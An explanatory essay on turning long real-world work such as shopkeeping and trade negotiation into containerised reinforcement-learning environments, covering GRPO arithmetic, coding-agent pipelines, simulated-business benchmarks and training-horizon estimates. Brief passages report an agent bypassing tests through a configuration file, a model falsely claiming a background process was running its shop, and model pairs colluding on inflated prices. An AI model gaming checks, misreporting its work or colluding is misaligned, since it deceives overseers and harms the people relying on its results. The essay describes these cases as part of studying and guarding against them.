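# Can running a business or negotiating a trade deal be put in a container for AI training?

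## What it means to put a task in a container

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models now use RL to train agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and click through websites to complete a task. Much of this training takes place inside containers. A container is a sealed, copyable package of software and files that starts in the same state every time.

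Fixing a bug in a program fits into such a package easily. Running a shop for a year or negotiating a trade agreement does not obviously fit, because the work takes real time, depends on other people and shows its results late. The three main proposals for teaching an agent such work are to simulate all of it, to train on the parts that do fit, and to let the agent learn in the live world. They differ in how much they keep of the training loop that works so well for bugs.

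### The training loop

Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them with training environments. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as the files on a disk or the state of a simulated website. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of the rental site Airbnb, with its listings, prices and filters. The instruction is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. Some people use "environment" to mean one container with one task, while others mean a whole collection.

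An episode, also called a rollout during training, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called a harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them in the environment and passes the output back for the model's next turn.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three stages at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In the first stage, the rollout, the current model works in the environment and leaves a record of everything it did. The training software then scores the record, for instance by the share of tests that pass. Finally, an algorithm uses the records and scores to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the changed model makes the next round of attempts. If attempts that start by reading the tests tend to score higher, the updates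 make that behavior more common without anyone writing a rule for it.

### One bug from start to finish

Suppose a calendar library gives the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February, and a user has reported the bug in an issue. The builder of the training task takes the library's repository, the folder that holds the code and its history, at a commit (a saved snapshot) from before a human programmer fixed the bug. The builder packs this snapshot and every program the library needs into a container image, a frozen template from which a machine can start any number of identical containers.

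Two sets of tests go with the task. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an openly documented training pipeline for coding agents, distinguishes fail-to-pass tests, which reproduce the bug and fail at the start, from pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and check that the agent's changes don't break the rest of the library. The tests themselves also need to be checked. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's training software first confirms that the human programmer's repair passes and that an empty repair fails. The empty repair passed on two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues, so an agent could have earned full marks on them by doing nothing. The check rejected both tasks.

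The training system then starts several containers from the image and runs the current model in each. Song and colleagues work on 32 bugs at a time with four attempts at each, so they use 128 containers. The model has a command line, a file editor and a command for submitting its work. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ. In one, it may reproduce the wrong weekday with a small script, find the faulty leap-year condition and correct it, while in another it might patch the symptom and break something else. An attempt ends when the model submits its work or reaches the limit on turns (150), time (90 minutes) or text.

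When the agent stops, Amazon's training software extracts a patch, which lists the lines the agent changed. Because an agent can tamper with its own container, the software starts a separate one from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. In Song and colleagues' basic scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues mention a case of reward hacking (earning the score without doing the task) in which an earlier agent used a configuration file to bypass the tests. Their software now leaves test-configuration files out of the patch. It deletes the containers once it has the reward.

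Even in a coding task, somebody has to decide when the episode ends. Early in the training run of Song and colleagues, about 20% of attempts hit a limit without submitting anything and scored zero, although roughly a quarter of them had fixed the bug. The model kept writing and rewriting its own tests. The researchers changed the rule so that unsubmitted code earns half the reward if it passes when the limit is reached. A shop has no submit command, so the builder of a shop environment has to pick an end date, and an agent that knows the date has reason to run down its stock beforehand.

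With these rules in place, RL raised the larger of their two models from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and the smaller from 27.6% to 33.4%. Both models had already been trained on worked examples from other models, so these modest gains came from trial and error alone, with only test results as feedback.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

A reward of 1 or 0 does not by itself tell the algorithm how strongly to change the model. The usual answer in this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task with one another and gives each an advantage:

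advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The update makes the text of the two passing attempts more likely and the text of the six failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Every word and command in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless command in a successful repair is reinforced as much as the decisive one. Such errors tend to cancel only across many groups, where pointless commands turn up in failures too.

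| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update on one task equals a direction, pointing from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, shown in the last column. The multiplier is largest when half the attempts pass. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, the multiplier is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A human teacher could say which of eight failures, if any, came close, but the algorithm receives only eight equal rewards.

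Variants of GRPO still compare attempts with one another but change the arithmetic. Song and colleagues measure each attempt against the average of the other attempts and skip the division, which in the example would give +0.86 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the discarded attempts go unused.

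A group of attempts gives no signal when they all succeed or all fail. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's pass rate and G is the group size. They applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems with known pass rates for one small model, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight, and 17% even with groups of 64. Song and colleagues found the same problem with software bugs. They had a model attempt each issue in their collection between 3 and 12 times, and dropped the issues it always solved or always failed, which were most of them.

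Environment builders therefore care a lot about pass rates. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These thresholds are rough, since one in 128 is only 0.8%. The formula shows why builders want a minimum. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time, compared with 27% for a group of 64 and about 8% for a group of 128. A task at 0% may also be impossible, and one founder wanted proof that a person could solve it blind. Builders may retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. For hard tasks, the method depends on dozens of attempts from the same starting point.

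### Six properties of the bug fix

The calendar bug supports dozens of attempts because it has six properties, which matter more than the packaging. Most builders use the container software Docker, but Barber and Denain note exceptions. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents without containers, isolating each task's workspace with operating system functions.

An engineer can reset the bug-fix task by deleting the used container and starting another from the image. Reset is one of the three basic commands in *OpenEnv*, Hugging Face's experimental common standard for environments, which has a technical committee that includes Nvidia and Microsoft. Cleaning a used container is harder than replacing it. Yan and colleagues found that the usual commands for restoring a repository leave other changes behind, such as installed packages and running processes. Their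 software either restores a recorded list of these or deletes the container.

A task in a container can also be copied and run in parallel on a scale no physical workplace allows. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes (isolated workspaces, in this case containers) for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 open at once. DeepSeek's system runs more than 380,000 at once, and a single job may request up to 32,000.

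In a bug-fixing task, the environment runs faster than the agent. A trivial command in one of Amazon's sandboxes returns in about two thousandths of a second, and in a sample of runs the sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. Huang and colleagues take advantage of this idle time by fitting up to 3,200 containers on one machine.

The task can be sealed off from the outside world, partly to keep the agent from finding the answer. The repository's later history contains the human repair, so *LEGO-RL* (2026), another training system for coding agents, hides that history while the agent works. *LEGO-RL* also packs everything the tests need into the image, so that no outside server can alter a result. The seal is often partial. Song and colleagues, for example, leave the network open for installing packages but block the two commands that display the history.

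Sealing the container lets an engineer repeat an attempt exactly, so that the same actions from the same start lead to the same result. A reset only restores the start. In *The Training Grounds*, a survey of environment designs, Lee (2026) points out that a tool such as live web search breaks this property, because the same query can return different pages on different days. Even bug-fixing tasks are only approximately repeatable. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference repairs of SWE-bench Verified under varying conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, which means identical code would have earned different rewards. Of those 15, 11 changed when outgoing network traffic was cut off.

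Finally, a program can grade the result within the same session, without a human judge. Tests miss some qualities, such as elegant design, but they produce a score in time for the next training update.

A real shop and a real negotiation look very different on the same list.

| Property | A year of shopkeeping | A trade negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Lacking. The owner can restore the accounts, but customers remember a bad delivery and the money is spent. | Lacking. A ministry that has seen an offer cannot forget it. |
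| Copied in parallel | Lacking. Two copies of the shop would compete for the same customers or serve different ones. | Lacking. There is one counterpart government and one set of talks. |
| Run at computer speed | Lacking. Orders, deliveries and seasons keep to the calendar. | Lacking. Delegations go home to consult ministers and industries. |
| Sealed off | Lacking. A shop cut off from the world sells nothing. | Lacking. Elections, prices and other talks move both sides, and a careless offer does real harm. |
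| Repeated exactly | Lacking. The same price in the same week of another year brings other orders. | Lacking. The same proposal may meet another minister, or another mood. |
| Graded automatically | Partly present. The books show a profit or loss, but late and mixed with luck. | Lacking. The parties value the outcome differently, and its effects take years to appear. |

The gaps make the group comparison less reliable. Suppose eight agents each run a real shop and two make a profit. GRPO would credit every decision in those two shops with +1.73, although the two may just have been on busier streets. The group average is a fair baseline only when all the attempts start from the same state and face the same world. With far more shops, the luck would average out, but opening real shops is slow and expensive.

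People are the source of almost every entry in the table. A shop's order database, price list and warehouse records are ordinary software and have all six properties, but its customers and suppliers do not. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) packaged an online clothing shop into one container image by using a program to generate the demand. The same sequence of actions reproduces the shop's accounts byte for byte, so a shop can be packaged once software replaces its customers. Removing the people from a negotiation takes away more of the task. Its draft texts and tariff schedules can be copied, but nearly everything that makes the work difficult lies in how the other side responds.

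### Human time, agent steps and calendar time

People describe both jobs as "long", and the word covers three quantities that come apart in practice.

One measure of a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses it for its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The two founders of Theta Software, a company that builds training environments, warn in AI Engineer's *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (2026) that people often misread this measure. A horizon of sixteen hours refers to tasks that take a person sixteen hours, and an agent may finish them much sooner. In their example, changing the colours throughout a large Excel workbook could take an analyst days by hand, but an agent can write a short script that does it in one pass.

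The number of steps the agent takes is a separate quantity, and it determines how much text the model has to produce and keep track of. Most of the successful bug fixes that Song and colleagues collected from other models took between 20 and 60 turns. Step counts depend on the model and the harness, so a count from one system is a poor guide to the count on another.

Calendar time is how long the world takes to respond. For the calendar bug, it is little more than the time it takes to run the tests. For a shop, it includes the weeks before a supplier delivers and the months before the season changes, during which the shopkeeper may have little to do.

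A simulated shop makes the three easy to tell apart. One scenario in *StoreBench* covers 30 days of trading. The agent gets 60 half-day windows with 20 operations in each, or at most 1,200 operations. The human experts who ran the same shop for comparison had at most twelve hours, about a day and a half of office work. The full-year scenario allows 365 windows of twelve operations, or 4,380 in total. *MerchantBench* (2026), another simulated shop, divides its year into 8,760 hourly steps and lets the agent act at every twelfth step, or 730 times.

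Both simulators can skip the waiting because their customers are programs, which can generate a week of orders at once. The agent still has to take the same steps, and the task keeps the difficulty that the human hours were meant to measure. Waiting may take up an even larger share of a negotiation. A delegation might exchange a few dozen substantial documents in eighteen months, which is a modest number of steps for an agent, and spend most of that time waiting for replies. A container can remove that wait only if something inside it can write the replies that the other government would have sent.

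## The case that a whole business can be simulated

The case for simulating a whole business is that an owner can do much of the work through a screen. The owner of an online clothing shop rarely meets a customer. She sees orders, return requests, suppliers' price lists and a bank balance, and responds by typing prices, quantities and short messages. A container would mostly have to supply short, standardised replies. If software can produce the records, messages and orders convincingly, and make them depend on what the operator does, an agent can practise the job on that software.

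*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026), which presents a method for generating business environments, uses notation that makes the argument more exact. The environment has a state s, which includes everything in its databases. An action a leads to the next state by a fixed rule, s′ = T(s, a). The agent never sees the state, only observations such as the output of a sales report, so it has to choose each action based on its history of actions and observations. Now suppose that a real shop and a simulated one give the same odds for the next observation after every possible history and action. No agent could tell the two apart, and the strategy that earned the most in one would also earn the most in the other. The simulator would need only to reproduce the pattern of raincoat orders at each price, in each season and after each late delivery, without containing a reason why anyone wants a raincoat.

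No simulator can fully meet that condition, because the possible histories include prices that no merchant has ever charged, and an agent in training will try some of them. Supporters accept a simulator that meets it only in part. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a simulated export business that keeps what they regard as the main difficulties of trading: noisy evidence, delayed results, a changing market, and duties that the owner can't put off, such as permits. They also argue against first testing an agent in a live business, where its mistakes can waste real money, mislead customers or break the law.

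### Who builds and sells simulated businesses

Many who make this case also sell simulated workplaces. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, recommends simulated worlds because agents can learn in them without putting live systems at risk. Nearly half of its new data projects involve RL environments. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises environments for office work and coding. AfterQuery, whose researchers built StoreBench, sells AI labs ready-made "worlds" such as Finance World and Tax World, according to Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack*. Another seller, micro1, offers a mock holding company.

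Two teams at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, built simulators. The Accio team built Business Arena, and the Qwen team built E-Commerce Bench, where it ranks its own language model. Other builders have less obvious stakes, including researchers at Princeton University and a partnership between the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA.

A commercial interest is a reason to check a design, but outsiders can check only what the builders publish. The Qwen team and the Sakana group have released their code. Raghuvanshi and colleagues withhold StoreBench's simulation engine and test scenarios so that no developer can train on them. Outsiders can recompute the scores of the released runs, but they can't run the simulation themselves. Raghuvanshi and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that StoreBench is a faithful simulation of an apparel store and "not a full merchant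 economy".

### How StoreBench works

StoreBench puts the agent in charge of Ostrelle, a fictional mid-sized clothing shop. Its container image holds a commerce backend, a simulation engine and a server for the agent's tools. For the backend, which stores the shop's products, orders and refunds, Raghuvanshi and colleagues used Medusa v2, an open-source platform built for real shops. The agent therefore works with real commerce software, and only the people and firms around it are simulated.

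The shop opens with 18 months of history in its database. About 2,500 customers have placed 3,320 orders, with busy and quiet seasons, regular buyers and a return rate of 14.7%. Some orders and returns are still open on the first day, so the agent starts with existing obligations. The researchers run 31 automatic checks to test whether this history is coherent before they publish an image. The shop can buy around 5,200 items from 40 vendors. The vendors differ in price, delivery time, minimum order, defect rate and reliability, and their prices drift at random within limits.

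The agent has 29 tools for jobs such as setting prices, shipping orders, refunding returns, looking up suppliers and buying stock. It gets a limited number of operations in each half-day window, and almost every tool use takes one, so reading a report leaves fewer for shipping parcels.

At the end of each window, the engine calculates how many people want to buy, using a hidden demand model based on each product's popularity, price, description quality and availability, as well as the season. It writes the resulting orders into Medusa's database with simulated dates, so even an agent that searches the database directly sees what look like ordinary orders. Returns arrive after a delay, and the agent is fined if it ignores them. The agent can learn about demand only from its own sales, so when a jacket stops selling, it has to work out whether the cause is the price, the season or a lack of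 stock.

Scripted shocks disturb this routine. The platform announces some in advance, while others appear only as rumours in vague trade-press language, without figures. The rest are silent, and the agent can detect them only from the shop's own sales. One scenario has a trade war that hits many suppliers at once, and another has a sudden, unannounced collapse in demand. In two scenarios, scripted rivals also take customers from the shop if its offers look worse than theirs.

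The exact replay described earlier depends on how the simulation draws its random numbers. If every draw came from a single stream, one extra action by the agent could use up a number and change every later order. StoreBench uses separate streams for separate purposes, so an action doesn't affect later draws unrelated to it. Eight agents that start with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the streams, therefore get the same luck, and differences in their profits come from their own decisions.

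### What the StoreBench scores show

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested seven models on 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days. Each scenario had three random seeds, making 33 combinations, or cells, and each model ran three times on every cell. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on profit, with smaller shares for reliable service and for staying on duty. For comparison, they also ran several scripted policies, which are fixed programs that operate the shop through the same tools. "Smart-triage" follows sensible rules of thumb, "rule-based" follows a simpler checklist, and "blast-list" ships everything without making any decisions.

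| Operator | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage (script) | 0.764 | 97% |
| Human experts | 0.708 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 36% |
| Rule-based (script) | 0.638 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 19% |
| Blast-list (script) | 0.463 | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 8% |

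The 97% pass rate makes the smart-triage script look better than it is. The researchers set the pass mark for each cell about halfway between the two best honest scripts, and smart-triage is nearly always one of them and usually the better. It fails in only one of the 33 cells, where the checklist happened to beat it. Mean scores are a fairer comparison, and smart-triage's is 0.064 higher than the best model's. The people who wrote the script had also written the shop's hidden rules, which no model or human participant knew.

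The human lead over the best model is only 0.008, and it depends on which attempts count. Each human score is one selected result per cell, while each model's score averages three unselected attempts. In three cells the researchers replaced an earlier completed attempt, twice with a coached retry by the same person and once with another person's run after a technical fault. If the earliest attempts counted instead, the human mean would fall to 0.656, below two of the models. Eleven people supplied the results, and one person supplied ten of them. The researchers also gave more of the later shifts to people who had done well, and the written briefing contained tips similar to the rules in smart-triage. However, the participants were at a disadvantage because they had to use an unfamiliar interface with rationed clicks. The study doesn't establish whether experienced shopkeepers are better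 than the best models at this job.

The human experts made slightly less profit than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they were more reliable than any model, shipping 96% of orders on time and dealing with 93% of returns. The models' most common failure was buying too little stock or buying it too late, which happened in 178 of 693 attempts. In 60 attempts the model never ordered any stock. Models also offered partial refunds to save money, but customers rejected them, and the eventual fine cost more than the full refund would have. A real shopkeeper would recognise all of these mistakes, which is some evidence that the simulated records pose the kind of problems a shopkeeper faces.

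The full year is the scenario closest to the job in question, and most models did much better on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all scored between 0.966 and 0.976, far above smart-triage. Muse Spark 1.2 rose from 0.387 to 0.862. But the year contains no scripted shocks, and the researchers ran it in a different harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, which let the models think at length and summarise their own history. They can't say which of these changes helped. The models also failed in a new way during the year. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a nonexistent background process was running the shop, and then waited.

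### Five other simulated businesses

This line of work began with *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had one language model run a single vending machine over roughly two thousand messages while another wrote the suppliers' emails. *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a year and adds dishonest suppliers, also played by a model.

Later builders mostly turned away from suppliers of this kind. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, object that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real firm would believe. Their own simulator gives the agent a subscription-software company with $1 million and no customers, and lets explicit rules decide almost everything. The number of new prospects in a customer group on a given day, for example, has an expected value of roughly this form:

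expected prospects = reputation × market saturation factor × season × social-media reaction × demand surge × (advertising effect + network effect)

The actual number of prospects is drawn at random around that value. Each prospect then subscribes if the quality on offer exceeds the minimum they accept at that price. Because the factors multiply, a 20% drop in reputation also makes every dollar of advertising 20% less effective. The agent sees none of these quantities and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints.

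*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes supplier negotiations without giving a language model control of the price. A program decides each offer, each concession and whether to accept, and the language model only puts the decision into words, so an agent can't use charm to get a discount that the program wouldn't grant. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are frauds. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar trap in a simulated startup that earns its money from contracts. Roughly a third of the clients offer attractive fees and then enlarge the job after the agent has accepted it, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent's conversation history covers only its last 20 turns, and an agent that doesn't write down which clients cheated it tends to work for them again.

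*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of every firm in a simulated coffee market. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade coffee, exchange messages and try to maximise their own income, while a program stands in for consumers. The model under test runs one roaster. This setup allows behaviour that no one scripted, including collusion. When the researchers gave both roasters a revenue target, some pairs of models agreed to sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. The drawback is that the result depends on which model runs the other firms.

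| Simulator | What the agent runs | Simulated time | Who plays the other parties | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoreBench, Raghuvanshi and colleagues | Online clothing shop | 30–45 days, or a year | Programs | In the short scenarios, the best of seven models scores 0.700 and a script 0.764 |
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | Subscription-software startup | 500 days | Programs, almost throughout | Three models end above their starting $1 million, and none matches a script |
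| CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues | One of two coffee roasters | 90 days | Language models run the other five firms, and a program plays consumers | The best of eight models earns $15,925 and a script $3,163 |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues | Cross-border wholesale shop | 30 days, with a year's festivals squeezed in | Simulated buyers and suppliers, and 60 scripted rival sellers | The best of 15 models averages $188,488, and an expert-designed strategy reaches $436,195 |
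| E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues | Up to four online shops | 365 days | Programs, with a language model wording the suppliers' replies | The best earner of 18 models turns ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 but ranks 16th at avoiding fraud |
| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | Startup that takes on contracts | One year | Programs | Three of 12 models consistently end above their starting $200,000 |

Alibaba's two simulators use real data, which counters the complaint that simulated businesses are invented. Business Arena takes 965 supplier offers from listings on Alibaba.com, its tariffs from World Bank data, and its seasonal patterns from American, European and Chinese retail statistics. E-Commerce Bench draws 6,886 products from Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's consumer marketplaces. The data set the starting prices and the calendar, but the builders still had to write the rules for how buyers respond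 to an agent's decisions.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether good business practice makes more money in their simulated market. They ran scripts in groups of two or three that differed in only one habit. A script that chose its products by studying demand ended up $63,600 richer than the better of two careless versions, one that bought in bulk at random and one that bought whatever was cheapest. Including full delivery costs in prices added $50,300 in the same kind of comparison. These tests make it less likely that the top models won through a quirk of the simulator. They can't show that the same habits would earn similar amounts in a real market, because the same team decided which habits count as good and built the simulated market.

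Scripts beat every model in CEO-Bench, in Business Arena and in StoreBench's shorter scenarios. But in CoffeeBench, which tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model earned five times as much as the script. The scripts differ in quality, so these results may not conflict. A win for a script shows only that someone who knows the simulated world can write down a good way to run the business.

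A more serious problem for the claim that these programs capture "running a business" in general is that models rank differently from one program to another. GPT-5.6 Sol earns the most of 18 models in E-Commerce Bench but comes sixth of seven in StoreBench's short scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads those scenarios, but in Business Arena it is among the weaker models and pays an average of $39,650 in fines for trading without permits, about half its starting capital. StoreBench's own full-year results suggest that part of the disagreement comes from different harnesses and settings. Another part probably comes from the simulated businesses rewarding different things. Real businesses differ too, and someone who runs a wholesale firm well may struggle with a boutique. A developer who wants an agent with general business skill would therefore need a great many simulated businesses.

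### What simulated workplaces cost

Paying people to build many replicas is expensive. A replica of an ordinary website costs around $20,000, according to an industry estimate that Barber and Denain cite. One of their interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product, such as the workplace chat service Slack. Tasks cost extra, mostly between $200 and $2,000 each, though a few especially complex programming tasks reach $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

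At these rates, the tasks can cost more than the replica they run in. Five hundred tasks for the $300,000 replica would add between $100,000 and $1 million. Buying cheap tasks is risky because the developer also has to pay for the computing used to train on them. Mechanize, another company in the business, estimates that this comes to about $2,400 per task, so a broken $200 task wastes far more than its price. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that many website clones on offer are buggy, hastily generated with AI and useless for training.

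The prices are for copies of software. A simulated shop also needs demand rules, suppliers and scripts to compare agents with, so the price of a website replica is a poor guide to the cost of building another simulation like StoreBench. Still, large developers can afford a lot of this work. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

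### Generating businesses automatically

Jeong and Yoon's method makes environments in bulk by having a language model write them. It starts from a short description of a business scenario and proceeds in steps:

1. It settles the identity of the company.
2. It lays out the company's software services and the connections between them.
3. It designs the database tables and fills them with starting data.
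4. It writes rules that should hold across services. An approved refund in the customer-service system might, for example, require a matching entry in the accounts.
5. It derives tasks from the finished world, each with its own instruction, changes to the starting data and checks on the result.

The software deliberately doesn't enforce the rules in the fourth step. If the agent approves the refund but forgets to update the accounts, nothing corrects the omission during the episode, but a database query finds it at the end. The agent can learn these rules from the company's internal documents.

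Jeong and Yoon produced 4,783 environments in this way, covering 14 industries and 50 countries, with 43,300 tasks. Making that many tasks by hand would cost between $9 million and $87 million at the prices Barber and Denain report. Jeong and Yoon also trained a model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to build the environments. Before training, it produced a valid environment for 3.3% of 30 new business descriptions. After training on records of earlier constructions, it did so for 83.3%, the same rate as the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 without any special training.

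A world counted as valid if it passed 12 automatic checks of its structure. The checks catch defects such as a rule meant to link two services that instead links a service to itself, a mistake GPT-5.4 made in 10 of the 30 cases. They don't test whether the company resembles a real one. A more important limit for simulating a year of running a shop is that these worlds change only when the agent acts, so customers don't place orders and suppliers don't raise prices on their own. The method can mass-produce back offices with consistent records and automatic grading, but not a changing market like StoreBench's, which people wrote and tuned.

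### Building from a real company's records

Another way to make a simulated company believable is to copy a real one. Scale AI's *RL Environments* presents Enterprise Atlas, a set of four simulated firms. One is based on the operating history of a real mobile game studio with 51 employees, covering 2023 to 2026 across ten software systems. Scale AI anonymised the records, then filled them in again so that they stay coherent. The environment has at least 76 scenarios in fields such as marketing, finance and product management, and the longest take an agent more than 500 tool calls. The other three are reconstructions of an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics company.

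Ali Ansari, who heads micro1, says in Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that developers have come to see the noise of real workplaces as necessary for testing models accurately. Invented companies tend to have complete files and clear instructions, whereas the records of a real decision may be spread over a chat thread, two contradictory spreadsheets and an unanswered email.

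Demand for such material has created a market in the records of defunct companies. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, sells their chat messages, emails and code for $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Scale AI offers to pay operating companies for anonymised records from their everyday systems. Google made the largest purchase described in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting. In August 2026, it paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. Removing names may not satisfy such objections, because a long exchange of messages can identify people by what they discuss.

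Nobody has shown that the expense is worthwhile. According to the same summary, no company has released a test that compares training on real company data with the alternatives, so the evidence that real records produce better agents is largely the claims of people who buy and sell them. The archives of failed startups also over-represent businesses that went wrong, though an agent could learn from practising in one if the grader rewards better decisions than the staff made.

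Even a perfect archive records only what happened. If an employee emailed a supplier in March 2024, the archive contains the supplier's reply to that email, but not to a different one that an agent might write in her place. As soon as the agent departs from the record, a program or a language model has to invent the reply, as it would for a fictional company.

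## The case that training on parts of the task is enough

An agent may not need to work through a whole simulated year to learn a year-long job. Most of a shopkeeper's work consists of tasks that take minutes or hours, such as reading a sales report, reordering jackets or settling a return. An agent could practise these one at a time, and StoreBench trained a model on short shop tasks. An agent could also take over a shop that another operator has run until October, and manage its stock, debts and annoyed customers for the last few weeks. Similarly, a negotiator could start from a draft treaty with six open clauses.

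Both methods shorten the training episode. Practising separate jobs works only if decisions that are good individually add up to a well-run business. Starting partway through the year keeps the decisions together, but it works only if skills learned in the later months carry over to the earlier ones.

### Effective horizon length

The vocabulary for this argument comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate depended partly on the "effective horizon length", her term for how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each such stretch gives the training algorithm one data point.

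She gave examples in an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. An animal lives for years before natural selection registers whether it reproduced. Her formula for the cost of training is:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

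F is the amount of arithmetic the model does in one second of work at human speed, and H is the effective horizon length, measured in those seconds. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of data points the model needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra estimated from existing models. If nothing else changes, doubling H doubles the arithmetic needed for training. A model that needed a million data points about shopkeeping would need a million simulated days if its work could be judged each day, and a million simulated years if it could be judged only from the annual accounts.

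Cotra considered any value of H from one second to several years plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the computation ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, which is roughly comparable to the ratio of a year to a second (about 32 million).

The case for training on parts of the task is that a designer can often choose the horizon, H. Cotra's example was making coffee: walking to the kitchen, putting the pot on, waiting and pouring. A grader could reward only the full cup, or each step in the right direction. She distinguished the timing of rewards from noise, such as a grader that reports the result only half the time. Running more attempts in parallel can average out noise, but shortening the horizon requires someone to invent rewards for intermediate steps.

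She also thought that some work has a shorter horizon than it seems to. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said, and much of the training goes into learning to write sensible English. She guessed that models trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour.

Cotra didn't claim that short horizons would be enough for everything. Natural selection may have tuned some human abilities over generations lasting years, and a model might need comparably long episodes to acquire them. She also noted that horizons had been growing. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 took into account roughly the next seven seconds, while those that played StarCraft and Dota in 2020 took into account the next five to ten minutes. The forecast built on these estimates put human-level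 AI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects that date as no longer plausible and reports that Cotra underestimated the growth in computing, but the concept of a horizon doesn't depend on the date.

### METR's time horizons as evidence

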